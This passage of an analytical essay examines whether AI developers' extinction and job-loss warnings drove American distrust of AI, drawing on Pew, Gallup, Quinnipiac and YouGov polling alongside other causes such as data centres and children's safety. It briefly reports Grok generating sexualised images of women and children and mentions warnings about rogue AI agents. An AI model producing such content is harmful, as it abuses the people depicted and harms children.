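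The three suspected motives do not deserve equal weight. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the best case that the warnings are advertising. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could wipe out civilisation. He thinks the warnings work as advertising "intentional or not", and that the danger can still be real. His claim is therefore compatible with most of what Alexander says. Because it concerns the warnings' effect, the companies' sincerity would not refute it.

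Admitting danger may earn a company trust among investors and corporate buyers. Gioino thinks Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk reassures them because they take it as a sign of diligence. The evidence suggests the opposite effect on ordinary customers, since the cards in Zhou's experiment made people less willing to rely on a chatbot. Serazio's own research also fits poorly with the idea that companies use fear to sell. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowerment. Developers' commercials nearly always promise to save people work, though Anthropic's commercial with a burning house is an exception.

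Regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a company can honestly fear its product and still prefer the rules that suit it best. The 2013 debate and Hedley's plan make it unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to win such rules, but they do not show whether a particular bill would favour Anthropic. That depends on the bill's terms, such as which companies it exempts and how much compliance would cost a small competitor.

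The idea that companies warn about extinction to distract people from present harms is the least convincing of the three. Hoes and Gilardi found no good evidence that reading about extinction makes people care less about those harms. Distraction also doesn't easily explain the best-known warning, Amodei's forecast about office jobs, since an executive who wanted people to forget what AI might soon do to them would be very unlikely to make it.

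The suspicion can affect people who have not weighed any of this. Jacob Coxon evidently expected it, because his resignation post insisted it was "not a marketing stunt". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI all surged immediately after Coxon resigned. Among the most active accounts were the White House, the venture capital firm a16z, political groups with ties to the industry and the *All-In* podcast. Because Johnston searched for accounts that spread these attacks, he cannot show how much of the public's suspicion comes from them. Some of the accounts also had no known ties to the industry, and the accusation may be true even if the accusers have an interest in making it.

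But even a false accusation of selfishness raises the listener's estimate of how likely a selfish company would be to issue the same warning. Once she thinks a selfish company would be more likely to issue it than an honest one, each new warning lowers her trust under Bayes' rule, however sincere it is. Denying the motive does little good, because a selfish company would deny it too. She would learn more from something a selfish company would be unlikely to do, such as turning down a government's demands at the risk of losing that government's business.

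## How public opinion of AI has moved

Checking whether developers' warnings turned Americans against AI requires polls that repeat the same question over several years, and few such polls began before ChatGPT. Our World in Data (2026), a research website based in Oxford, lists two YouGov surveys on automation and robot intelligence among the few sources for long-run trends. The most useful series on worry about AI comes from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation.

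### Concern and excitement since 2021

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) lists six readings, the latest from a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The last two columns show the share who are more concerned in two age groups, taken from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), published in August.

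| Asked in | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

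Nearly all of the rise happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Most of it came from people who had mixed feelings, whose share fell by 10 points, while the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. The national figure has barely moved since then, and chance alone could explain the differences between 50%, 51% and 52%.

Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021, using the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and giving recognising speech and pictures as examples, which may have made AI sound less threatening. But the new wording produced almost the same answers in December 2022, so the change can't explain the jump that followed.

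Although the national figure has been flat since 2023, concern had risen by 13 points among adults under 30 by 2026 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the difference in direction is clear.

### Harm, jobs and trust

Other pollsters ask people to judge what AI does rather than say how they feel about it. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results, from May 2026. Quinnipiac University, which phones randomly generated numbers, asks about harm and good in people's "day-to-day lives". Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults with one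 from April 2025. YouGov asks its online panel about AI's effects on society. YouGov (2025) covers late 2024 and 2025, and YouGov (2026) covers spring 2026.

| Question | Pollster | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| More harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
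| Negative effects on society | YouGov | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025) | 46% (spring 2026) |
| Fewer jobs within 10 years | Gallup | 75% (2023), 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
| Fewer jobs within 20 years | Pew | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Fewer job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Workers worried about their own job, hours or pay | YouGov | 35% (July 2023), 35% (June 2025) | 36% (spring 2026) |

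Gallup's series fell and then rose again, while Pew's stayed level. Both can be right, because people may remain uneasy about AI while deciding that it has done less damage than they expected. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier polls, likewise found mixed evidence on whether people were becoming more positive or more negative. Gallup's series shows a sharp turn against AI since 2025, but this appears to have returned opinion to where it was in 2023.

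Poll results are most consistent on the number of jobs in the country. All three pollsters who asked about it found more pessimism in 2026 than when they last asked. Results differ on people's fears for their own work. YouGov's figure has hardly changed in three years, but Quinnipiac found that the share of workers concerned that AI may make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30% in the year to March 2026. The two pollsters asked different questions. A shorter working week would count as a loss in YouGov's question but not in Quinnipiac's, and "obsolete" suggests a whole occupation disappearing, a common theme in the news that year.

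Trust in AI has changed less than the expectation that it will do harm. Quinnipiac found no real change over the same year in how often people think they can trust information from AI. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, though it remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20%, so young people again account for much of the change.

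### Different questions, different publics

Any single figure for what Americans think of AI depends heavily on which answers people can choose. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data that recruited people at random. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

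Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but by very different margins. Pew found 52% negative and 9% positive, a ratio of nearly six to one, while Quinnipiac's ratio in March was well under two to one, at 55% to 34%. Pew and Gallup offer a middle answer, which many people choose, but Quinnipiac asks people to pick a side. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 42% negative and 17% positive in February and March. In October, Ipsos found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

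YouGov's polls show how much wording matters. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, and 16% of respondents expected AI to have mainly positive effects on society. About three weeks later, it offered "neither positive nor negative" instead and labeled the positive answers "very" and "somewhat" rather than "entirely" and "mostly", and 31% gave a positive answer. The negative share barely changed, at 47% in one poll and 46% in the other. Optimism about AI seems to be mild and sensitive to wording, while negative opinion seems to stay the same however the question is worded. YouGov selects respondents from a volunteer panel and weights them to resemble the population, so its trends are more reliable than its exact percentages.

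At least one poll has found mostly favourable views of AI. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports that HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026 and found 56% favourable to AI and 36% unfavourable. NBC News had found 26% positive and 46% negative that spring. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents gave neither answer, compared with 8% of HarrisX's, so HarrisX probably pushed undecided people towards a side. That can't be the whole explanation, because Quinnipiac also had few undecided people and found a negative majority. Perhaps some voters like AI as a product and still expect it to do harm. It would be unwise to rely much on HarrisX's figure, though, because so many other polls have found unfavourable views.

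People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. When asked about their own lives, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. One would expect this gap if people's opinions came partly from the news, since they know their own lives firsthand but learn about society mostly from other people's reports. One would also expect it if AI were badly harming a minority of people and everyone else had noticed.

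Support for slowing AI down is higher than almost any measure of worry about it. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. But few people want AI abolished. Quinnipiac's September poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered four options. In that poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people preferred slowing to stopping, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances.

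### Fear for human survival

Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. "Concerned" is ambiguous, though. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may be very concerned, but so may someone who puts the chance at 1%, because extinction would be so bad.

Asking about likelihood gives a much lower figure. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, a measure of *salience*, or how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them. A quarter of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, held that view but did not name AI among their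 top two issues.

It is unclear why some people expect the end of humanity but care more about prices. Some may have meant an event centuries away. Others may have chosen "likely" without picturing anything so severe, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants perhaps did. Either way, a large part of the public can agree with a developer's warning without basing their vote on it. The poll predates the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so the issue may have become more important to the public since.

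Fear of extinction has not risen steadily with the warnings either. YouGov found that 37% of Americans were concerned in March 2025 that AI would end the human race, and 43% in June. But in 2023 the figure was already 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates were much less concerned than both groups that year, overall concern fell between 2023 and early 2025, although Altman, Amodei and others had not withdrawn their warnings.

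### More use and more worry

Americans became more worried about AI while using it more. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, that 24% used them every day, and that the share using ChatGPT had more than doubled since 2023. The share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%.

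In most polls, frequent users of AI are less negative about it than other people. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive impact on society and 27% a negative one. Annenberg found heavy users more negative than positive, at 34% to 23%, but non-users were more negative still, at 46% to 11%. If experience alone drove opinion, the growth in use should have made the country more positive about AI. Either something else outweighed the effect of experience, or experience has little effect and people who already like AI use it more.

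For extinction, the relationship is reversed. In an earlier poll, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey in which 36% of all respondents shared this concern, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People who follow AI closely have presumably heard more warnings from developers, so this mildly supports Baker. But they have also seen more of what the models can do, and may have become concerned for that reason instead.

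### Comparing the dates

AI developers have warned of danger since 2015, so any later rise in public worry follows some warning. The timing is informative only when researchers can compare a particular rise with a particular statement.

| Change | Size | Period | Events in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | +14 | December 2022 to August 2023 | ChatGPT spreads, GPT-4, extinction statement |
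| Negative effects on society (YouGov) | +7 | December 2024 to April 2025 | Before Amodei's forecast about office jobs |
| Negative effects on society (YouGov) | +6 | April to June 2025 | Amodei's forecast |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | +11 | April 2025 to March 2026 | Job forecasts, *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | −2 | March to September 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation |

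In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 37% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI. The share in Pew's latest poll is 52%, so statements made after November 2021 can account for at most 15 points of it, if concern would otherwise have stayed level. But concern might have fallen without the warnings, since a free and useful product could have won people over. In that case, the warnings would have kept the industry from gaining goodwill, and no poll would show the loss. Amodei can still fairly point out that most of the concern predates those statements.

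The 2023 jump matters most, but the dates of Pew's polls don't show what caused it. The December 2022 poll took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when many Americans had not yet tried it, and the next came about two months after the extinction statement. Between the two polls, people encountered ChatGPT, read about cheating in schools, and heard from Altman and Hinton. The jump came too early for the forecasts about office jobs to have caused it, but the extinction statement could have. Monthly polls during those eight months would have settled much of the argument between Baker and Amodei.

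The evidence on whether the job forecasts changed opinion is mixed. In YouGov's series, 7 of the 13 points of increase came before Amodei's interview with Axios. Within weeks of the interview, Pew found national concern at 50%, a point lower than the previous summer. YouGov's June poll found that only 31% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, down from 48% in August 2024, so any fear the forecast caused among workers had not shown up by then. The belief that AI destroys jobs can't have started with Amodei, because three-quarters of Americans already held it in a 2023 Gallup poll.

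Evidence from the following year seems to support Baker more. By spring 2026, 41% of workers told YouGov that their own industry would lose jobs, and Quinnipiac's figure for job opportunities in general had risen 14 points since the previous April, far more than chance would produce. The rise among the young also fits a forecast about entry-level work, which affects them most. But their concern in Pew's series had already risen 8 points between August 2024 and June 2025, a period almost entirely before the interview. Young people were also the ones applying for those jobs, and may have noticed the state of the market for themselves.

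Coxon's resignation is the clearest test of whether a single event changes public opinion, because so many people heard about it within days. Quinnipiac published its second poll of the year three weeks later, and introduced it by mentioning the recent warnings about rogue AI agents. In that poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, no higher than in March. Opinion on the pace of development hardly moved either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. The two pollsters offered different answer choices, so the similar results are weaker evidence of stable opinion than they appear.

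Answers to other questions may have changed more. Coxon warned about extinction, and people can believe him without expecting trouble in their "day-to-day lives". Quinnipiac had no earlier figure for fear about human survival to compare with its 73%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, describes a rapid increase in concern that month. A large, sudden effect on how much everyday harm people expect is therefore unlikely, but an effect on fears of catastrophe is quite possible. These dates also cannot rule out a slow effect, in which years of warnings make people readier to believe the next piece of bad news.

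### Comparing countries and parties

Anyone with an internet connection can read Amodei's and Altman's essays or watch clips of the two men, yet people in most countries have not come to dislike AI, which suggests that their warnings alone are not enough to cause dislike. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of people in the United States called AI's present impact on society negative and 10% called it positive, while most saw a mixture.

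Gallup and Microsoft found an even wider difference in a survey of 37 countries published in September 2026. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of the countries, and that in 25 a majority of adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. The three countries where positive feelings did not outweigh negative ones were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quotes Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, who thinks that people already living with stress and worry may carry some of it over to AI. That is plausible for Palestine, where Amodei's warnings are an unlikely cause of public opinion. Diego-Rosell adds that the data can't separate feelings about AI from people's wider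 circumstances.

The comparison rules out the simplest version of Baker's claim, that hearing these executives is enough to turn a public against AI. A subtler version could still be true, because people in some countries hear them more often than people in others. Americans get the warnings in their own language, from local news and from senators, while a farmer in Indonesia may never have heard of Amodei. Gault notes that company insiders had been telling Americans for months that AI could end all life.

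The countries where Gallup found the most worry fit this version well. Diego-Rosell lists the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta, and in all six a large share of the population reads English. All six are also rich, so wealth could explain the pattern equally well. Results from Germany and France, which are rich but follow less news in English, would help separate the two explanations, but Diego-Rosell had not yet seen them. Even in the six countries he lists, positive feelings outweighed negative ones. Canadians and Britons hear mostly the same executives as Americans do, in the same language, but have come to like AI somewhat more than Americans have, which suggests that something particular to the United States is affecting opinion there.

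There is a further difficulty. These surveys compare how people feel, and Baker's claim is about how their feelings *changed*. If Indonesians liked new technology more than Americans did long before ChatGPT, the present gap tells us nothing about warnings. A better test would compare changes:

effect ≈ (change where people heard the warnings) − (change where they did not)

If concern rose by 15 points in a country where people had heard many warnings and by 9 in a similar country where they had heard few, the warnings would account for about 6 points of the rise, provided that concern would otherwise have risen equally in both. These figures are invented, and two countries that similar would be hard to find.

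Comparing American liberals and conservatives is a rough substitute, because both groups live in the same country and have access to the same statements. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives it barely changed, going from 45% to 44% over three years of warnings that included Hubinger's. Conservatives may have heard fewer of the warnings, or discounted them after hearing Sacks and others call them a sales technique. Liberals may have become more afraid of AI because they dislike the people who now run the industry and the government. If the warnings had any effect, it differed greatly between the two groups.

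## Other causes of distrust in AI

Americans had plenty of reasons to dislike AI unrelated to anything Amodei or Altman said. Many already distrusted large companies, some feared for their jobs, and others had learned that a developer wanted to build a data centre near their homes. Several of these reasons are easier to document than the effect of the warnings, but they don't all match the timing of the distrust equally well.

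### The reasons people give

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports people's answers to an open-ended question about why they rated AI's risks to society as they did. Of the 57% who rated the risks as high, 27% said mainly that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. New Space Economy (2025), which summarises the same survey, adds that 9% mentioned lost jobs.

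About a tenth of all adults (0.17 × 0.57) worried about control, the concern closest to the developers' gravest warnings. Even they may not have been thinking of extinction; one man Pew quotes thought society would be too slow to regulate AI. The most common answer, that AI makes people worse at thinking, is not among the developers' main warnings.

Such answers are only weak evidence about causes, and they depend on how the question is asked. In an October 2026 poll that listed the dangers, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs and 33% of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). But someone can think a danger is serious and still dislike AI for other reasons.

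### Distrust of companies and government

Amodei thinks the public's view of AI comes from "a crisis of trust". According to Ma, Amodei wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

Americans have little confidence in their institutions. Gallup (2026) found that in June 2026, 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, 17% in big business and 9% in Congress. The average for 14 institutions was 27%, one point above the 2023 record low, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026).

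The timing fits Amodei's explanation less well. Gallup's average for a smaller set of nine institutions fell from 36% in 2020 to 27% in 2022 and 26% in 2023 (Washington Times, 2023). Most of that fall came before Pew's measure of concern about AI jumped in 2023. Confidence in large technology companies then fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2026, while Pew's national figure hardly moved. An old distrust can help explain why many Americans were already concerned in 2021, but it can explain the 2023 jump only in combination with something new, such as ChatGPT.

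Studies that compare individuals give some support to distrust as an explanation for worry about AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how much eight possible results of AI worried them. They also asked whether "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should have the freedom to innovate. In a regression, which compares people who are otherwise similar, each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale went with 0.17 points less worry and 0.38 points more support for developing AI, or about 1 point and 2.3 points across the full scale. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT also worried less, as did those who trusted science more, while political party made no clear difference.

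Answers to the Silicon Valley question are an imperfect measure of trust, though. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason will probably want its inventors to have less freedom, so the dislike may have come before the distrust. Palm and colleagues also did not ask whether people had heard developers' warnings, so they could not compare the two explanations.

A larger survey seems to contradict them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that trust in technology firms and in government had no clear connection with support for regulating AI. People who thought AI was risky did want more regulation. But the analysis compared people who saw AI as equally risky. If distrust makes people see AI as riskier and therefore want regulation, this comparison would show an effect of perceived risk but none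 of distrust. Support for regulation is also different from dislike of AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a broader version of the distrust explanation. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that women and people on lower incomes worried more about AI. Of all respondents, 33% believed that AI developers had the public's interests and safety in mind, while 42% believed they did not. Surveys by the public relations firm Edelman find that poorer people also trust institutions less and more often hold a grievance against them. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people see AI as part of a system that is making their lives harder, and call this a "grievance complex". Cooley PubCo (2025) reports that six in ten of Edelman's respondents had a moderate or high sense of grievance.

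I find the idea plausible, but 

two separate links with income don't establish a link between grievance and worry about AI. Poorer people might worry about AI because their work is easier to automate, and distrust institutions for unrelated reasons. Palm and colleagues even found slightly more worry among Americans with higher incomes, once they compared otherwise similar people. A proper test would measure grievance and worry about AI in the same individuals and compare those with the same income.

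### Benefits that have not arrived

Amodei also accepts some of the blame on the industry's behalf. The criticism he considers most accurate is that AI companies made "big promises" about helping the world and have not kept them so far. He thinks actually curing cancer would win back trust. YouGov similarly concluded from a set of interviews that Americans want AI that "earns trust through proof rather than hype".

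Richard Edelman, who heads the public relations firm, describes the problem differently, as a "lack of understanding of the benefits to the average consumer" (Edelman 2025). If he is right, better communication would help, as Baker believes. Edelman's firm sells communication, so he has an interest in this diagnosis.

Most Americans already expect AI to help medical research, the benefit Baker most wants to hear about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, in which 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. Yet only 18% expected its overall effect on the country to be positive. Medicine was the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists. Telling people again that AI will help doctors may therefore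 change little, unless the message includes a result they can see for themselves.

Disappointment over unmet promises can't explain the jump in concern in 2023, which came within months of ChatGPT's launch, too early for many people to have expected results such as a cure for cancer. It could explain why concern did not fall afterwards. But when Pew asked people who rated AI's benefits as low for their main reason, the most common answer, given by about a third, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, which is a complaint about harm rather than unmet promises.

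Frequent users of AI were again less negative than other people in the Annenberg survey, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, education, income and other characteristics. How much people had heard about AI did not predict their outlook once the researchers controlled for AI use. This counts slightly against Baker's argument, since people who hear a lot about AI presumably hear more warnings, but they also hear more good news.

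### Fear for jobs

Pew Research Center found that job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern about AI in 2021, four years before Amodei's forecast about office work. It becomes more prominent when people think about the future. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* reports on a poll with an open-ended question about how AI would change things over the next five years. Roughly one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or wealth going to the technology's owners, by far the most common theme.

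Some of that fear comes from executives. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers in March and April 2026. One question included an AI executive's forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and 48% responded with fear or firm opposition. Many talked about their own work and households. Everyone who answered the question was given the forecast, so the poll cannot show how many were already afraid.

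Employers' decisions can also cause distrust in AI, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the forecasts. A prediction that alarms workers can help sell AI to their managers. TechRadar's opinion piece *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* gives a firsthand account of a private event where managers applauded a speaker's prediction that AI would erase up to half of the global workforce within ten years. If one of those managers then stops hiring, her staff will fear AI because of the hiring freeze, even though a forecast helped cause it.

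If developers had said nothing about job losses, this would therefore have removed only part of the fear. Employers have a reason to buy a tool that saves on wages even if no chief executive mentions unemployment. To learn how much the forecasts add to the fear, researchers could compare workers whose employers have cut jobs with similar workers whose employers have not, and ask both groups whether they had heard the forecasts.

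### Data centres

Opposition to data centres is central to Baker's complaint, and most opponents give local reasons for it. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of adults opposed building one locally in March 2026, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power station. In a follow-up survey in April, half of the opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources, chiefly water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

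Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. If dislike of AI drove the opposition, as Baker argues, the two should have risen together. Heavy users of AI, who think better of it, were also almost as opposed as people who never used it (60% and 64%). Environmental concern did grow over a similar period. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share extremely or very concerned about this impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, largely because concern grew among Democrats.

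People may still object to data centres partly because they dislike AI, even if they don't say so. Someone who fears AI might complain about noise from either a hospital or a data centre, but put up with it only from the hospital. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) offered people who did not support a local data centre a hypothetical one-time tax rebate. The median amount needed to win their support was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Money can make up for noise and higher bills, so the answers suggest that many objections are of that kind. However, it is easy to accept a hypothetical rebate, and a person who fears AI may do so because she thinks one more data centre makes no difference.

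Whatever its cause, opposition to data centres blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to Axios, citing CNBC. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion data centre. Baker's suggestion that companies explain what data centres do for local people addresses these disputes more directly than a change in Amodei's tone would. His favourite example, tax revenue, may not be the best one, since only 13% of supporters in Gallup's survey mentioned it, while 55% mentioned jobs.

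### Children, copied work and unequal gains

Americans in the Annenberg survey were more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's safety online, where pessimists outnumbered optimists by 50 points, than about its effect on jobs, where the gap was 46 points. The Seismic Foundation found that 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI, even before the news of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a lawsuit. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides became prominent in August 2025, and that searches for "AI extinction" remained very low despite the 2023 statement. Searches measure curiosity rather than opinion, but particular deaths attracted more curiosity than executives' warnings did.

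AI products have caused outrage in other ways. Slingshot Strategies asked people about an incident in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. The most common response was outrage and disgust, at 34%, while 13% had not heard of the incident. Melbourne Business School's global study, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that 43% of people had personally experienced or witnessed negative outcomes of AI.

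There is less evidence about whether the copying of writers' and artists' work causes distrust. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Calling AI a thief was one of the strongest signs that a person did not trust it, but the metaphor could refer to taking jobs as well as copying creative work. Over the same period, the metaphors became 41% warmer on the researchers' measure. One would not expect this if the extinction statement, published in the month the study began, had steadily turned people against AI. However, the participants came from a website for paid online studies and may have used AI more than most people.

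Many people worry that AI will increase economic inequality, and this worry varies more by party than by income. In the ABC News poll, 54% of people rated this risk as high, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans doing so. The share was similar at all income levels, so people's own finances do not seem to be the main reason.

### How distrust and warnings combine

Distrust of AI companies can make their warnings more believable and their promises less so. Someone who thinks the companies care only about profit will readily believe that they plan to replace workers, but will suspect a trick when they promise cures for disease. Xu and colleagues' experiment with search summaries fits this pattern.

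People can also accept a warning but distrust the person who gives it. Slingshot Strategies quoted Musk's statement that AI is a "fundamental existential risk" and asked respondents whether they trusted him to manage it. The warning resonated with many, but a majority did not trust him, and several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about. For them, the frightening message and an old suspicion of powerful businessmen reinforced each other, so it makes little sense to attribute their distrust to only one.

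### How much the warnings could explain

A simple calculation shows what the warnings would have had to achieve. Let c be the share of adults who are already more concerned than excited, h the share who hear a warning, and p the share of previously unconcerned hearers whom it makes concerned. If the warning reaches both groups equally, then

rise in concern = (1 − c) × h × p

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of adults heard a warning and that it convinced 10% of those who heard it and were not already concerned. Concern would rise from Pew's 2021 figure of 37% by 0.63 × 0.60 × 0.10, or about 3.8 points. That is less than a third of the 13-point rise Pew measured by June 2025, and about a quarter of the 15-point rise by June 2026. The table shows the results for other values of the two invented figures.

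| Heard a warning | Changed their minds | Rise in concern | Share of the 15-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1.9 points | 13% |
| 60% | 10% | 3.8 points | 25% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.6 points | 50% |
| 90% | 20% | 11.3 points | 76% |
| 60% | 40% | 15.1 points | all of it |

If 60% of adults heard the warnings, the warnings would have had to persuade about 40% of the unconcerned people who heard them to explain the whole rise. If every adult in the country heard one, that figure would be 24%. Amodei's claim that warnings are not the *primary* cause holds if they explain less than half of the rise, which at 60% exposure means they persuaded fewer than one in five of the unconcerned people who heard them.

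Of the three inputs, only the starting level of concern was measured directly. No poll described here asked people whether they had heard a developer's warning. Annenberg found that 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, but that includes material on recipes, share prices and medicine. The best guide to p is Hoes and Gilardi's experiment. The rise from 40% to 46% calculated earlier from their result means that the headlines changed the minds of about 10% of those who were not worried. That figure is rough because it depends on an assumed distribution of answers to a question that differs from Pew's, and it doesn't account for the effect fading or for people seeing such headlines repeatedly.

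The formula also leaves out the effect of trust on persuasion. Suppose a warning persuades 15% of people who distrust companies and 5% of those who trust them. If the unconcerned hearers are evenly divided between the two groups, the warning persuades 10% of them overall and concern rises by 3.8 points, as before. If 70% of them are distrustful, it persuades 12% and concern rises by 4.5 points. The extra rise requires both the warning and the added distrust, so Baker and Amodei could each count it as evidence for his own explanation.

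## Whether the fear was unnecessary

Regardless of how much developers' warnings contributed to the public's fear of AI, critics who call that fear unnecessary may mean that it is greater than the danger, that people fear the wrong danger, or that the fear does damage and leads to nothing useful. Judging whether people are too afraid requires an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a disaster. Judging whether they fear the wrong thing requires comparing several dangers. Anyone who blames fear for damage has to show what frightened people did and that they would not have done it anyway.

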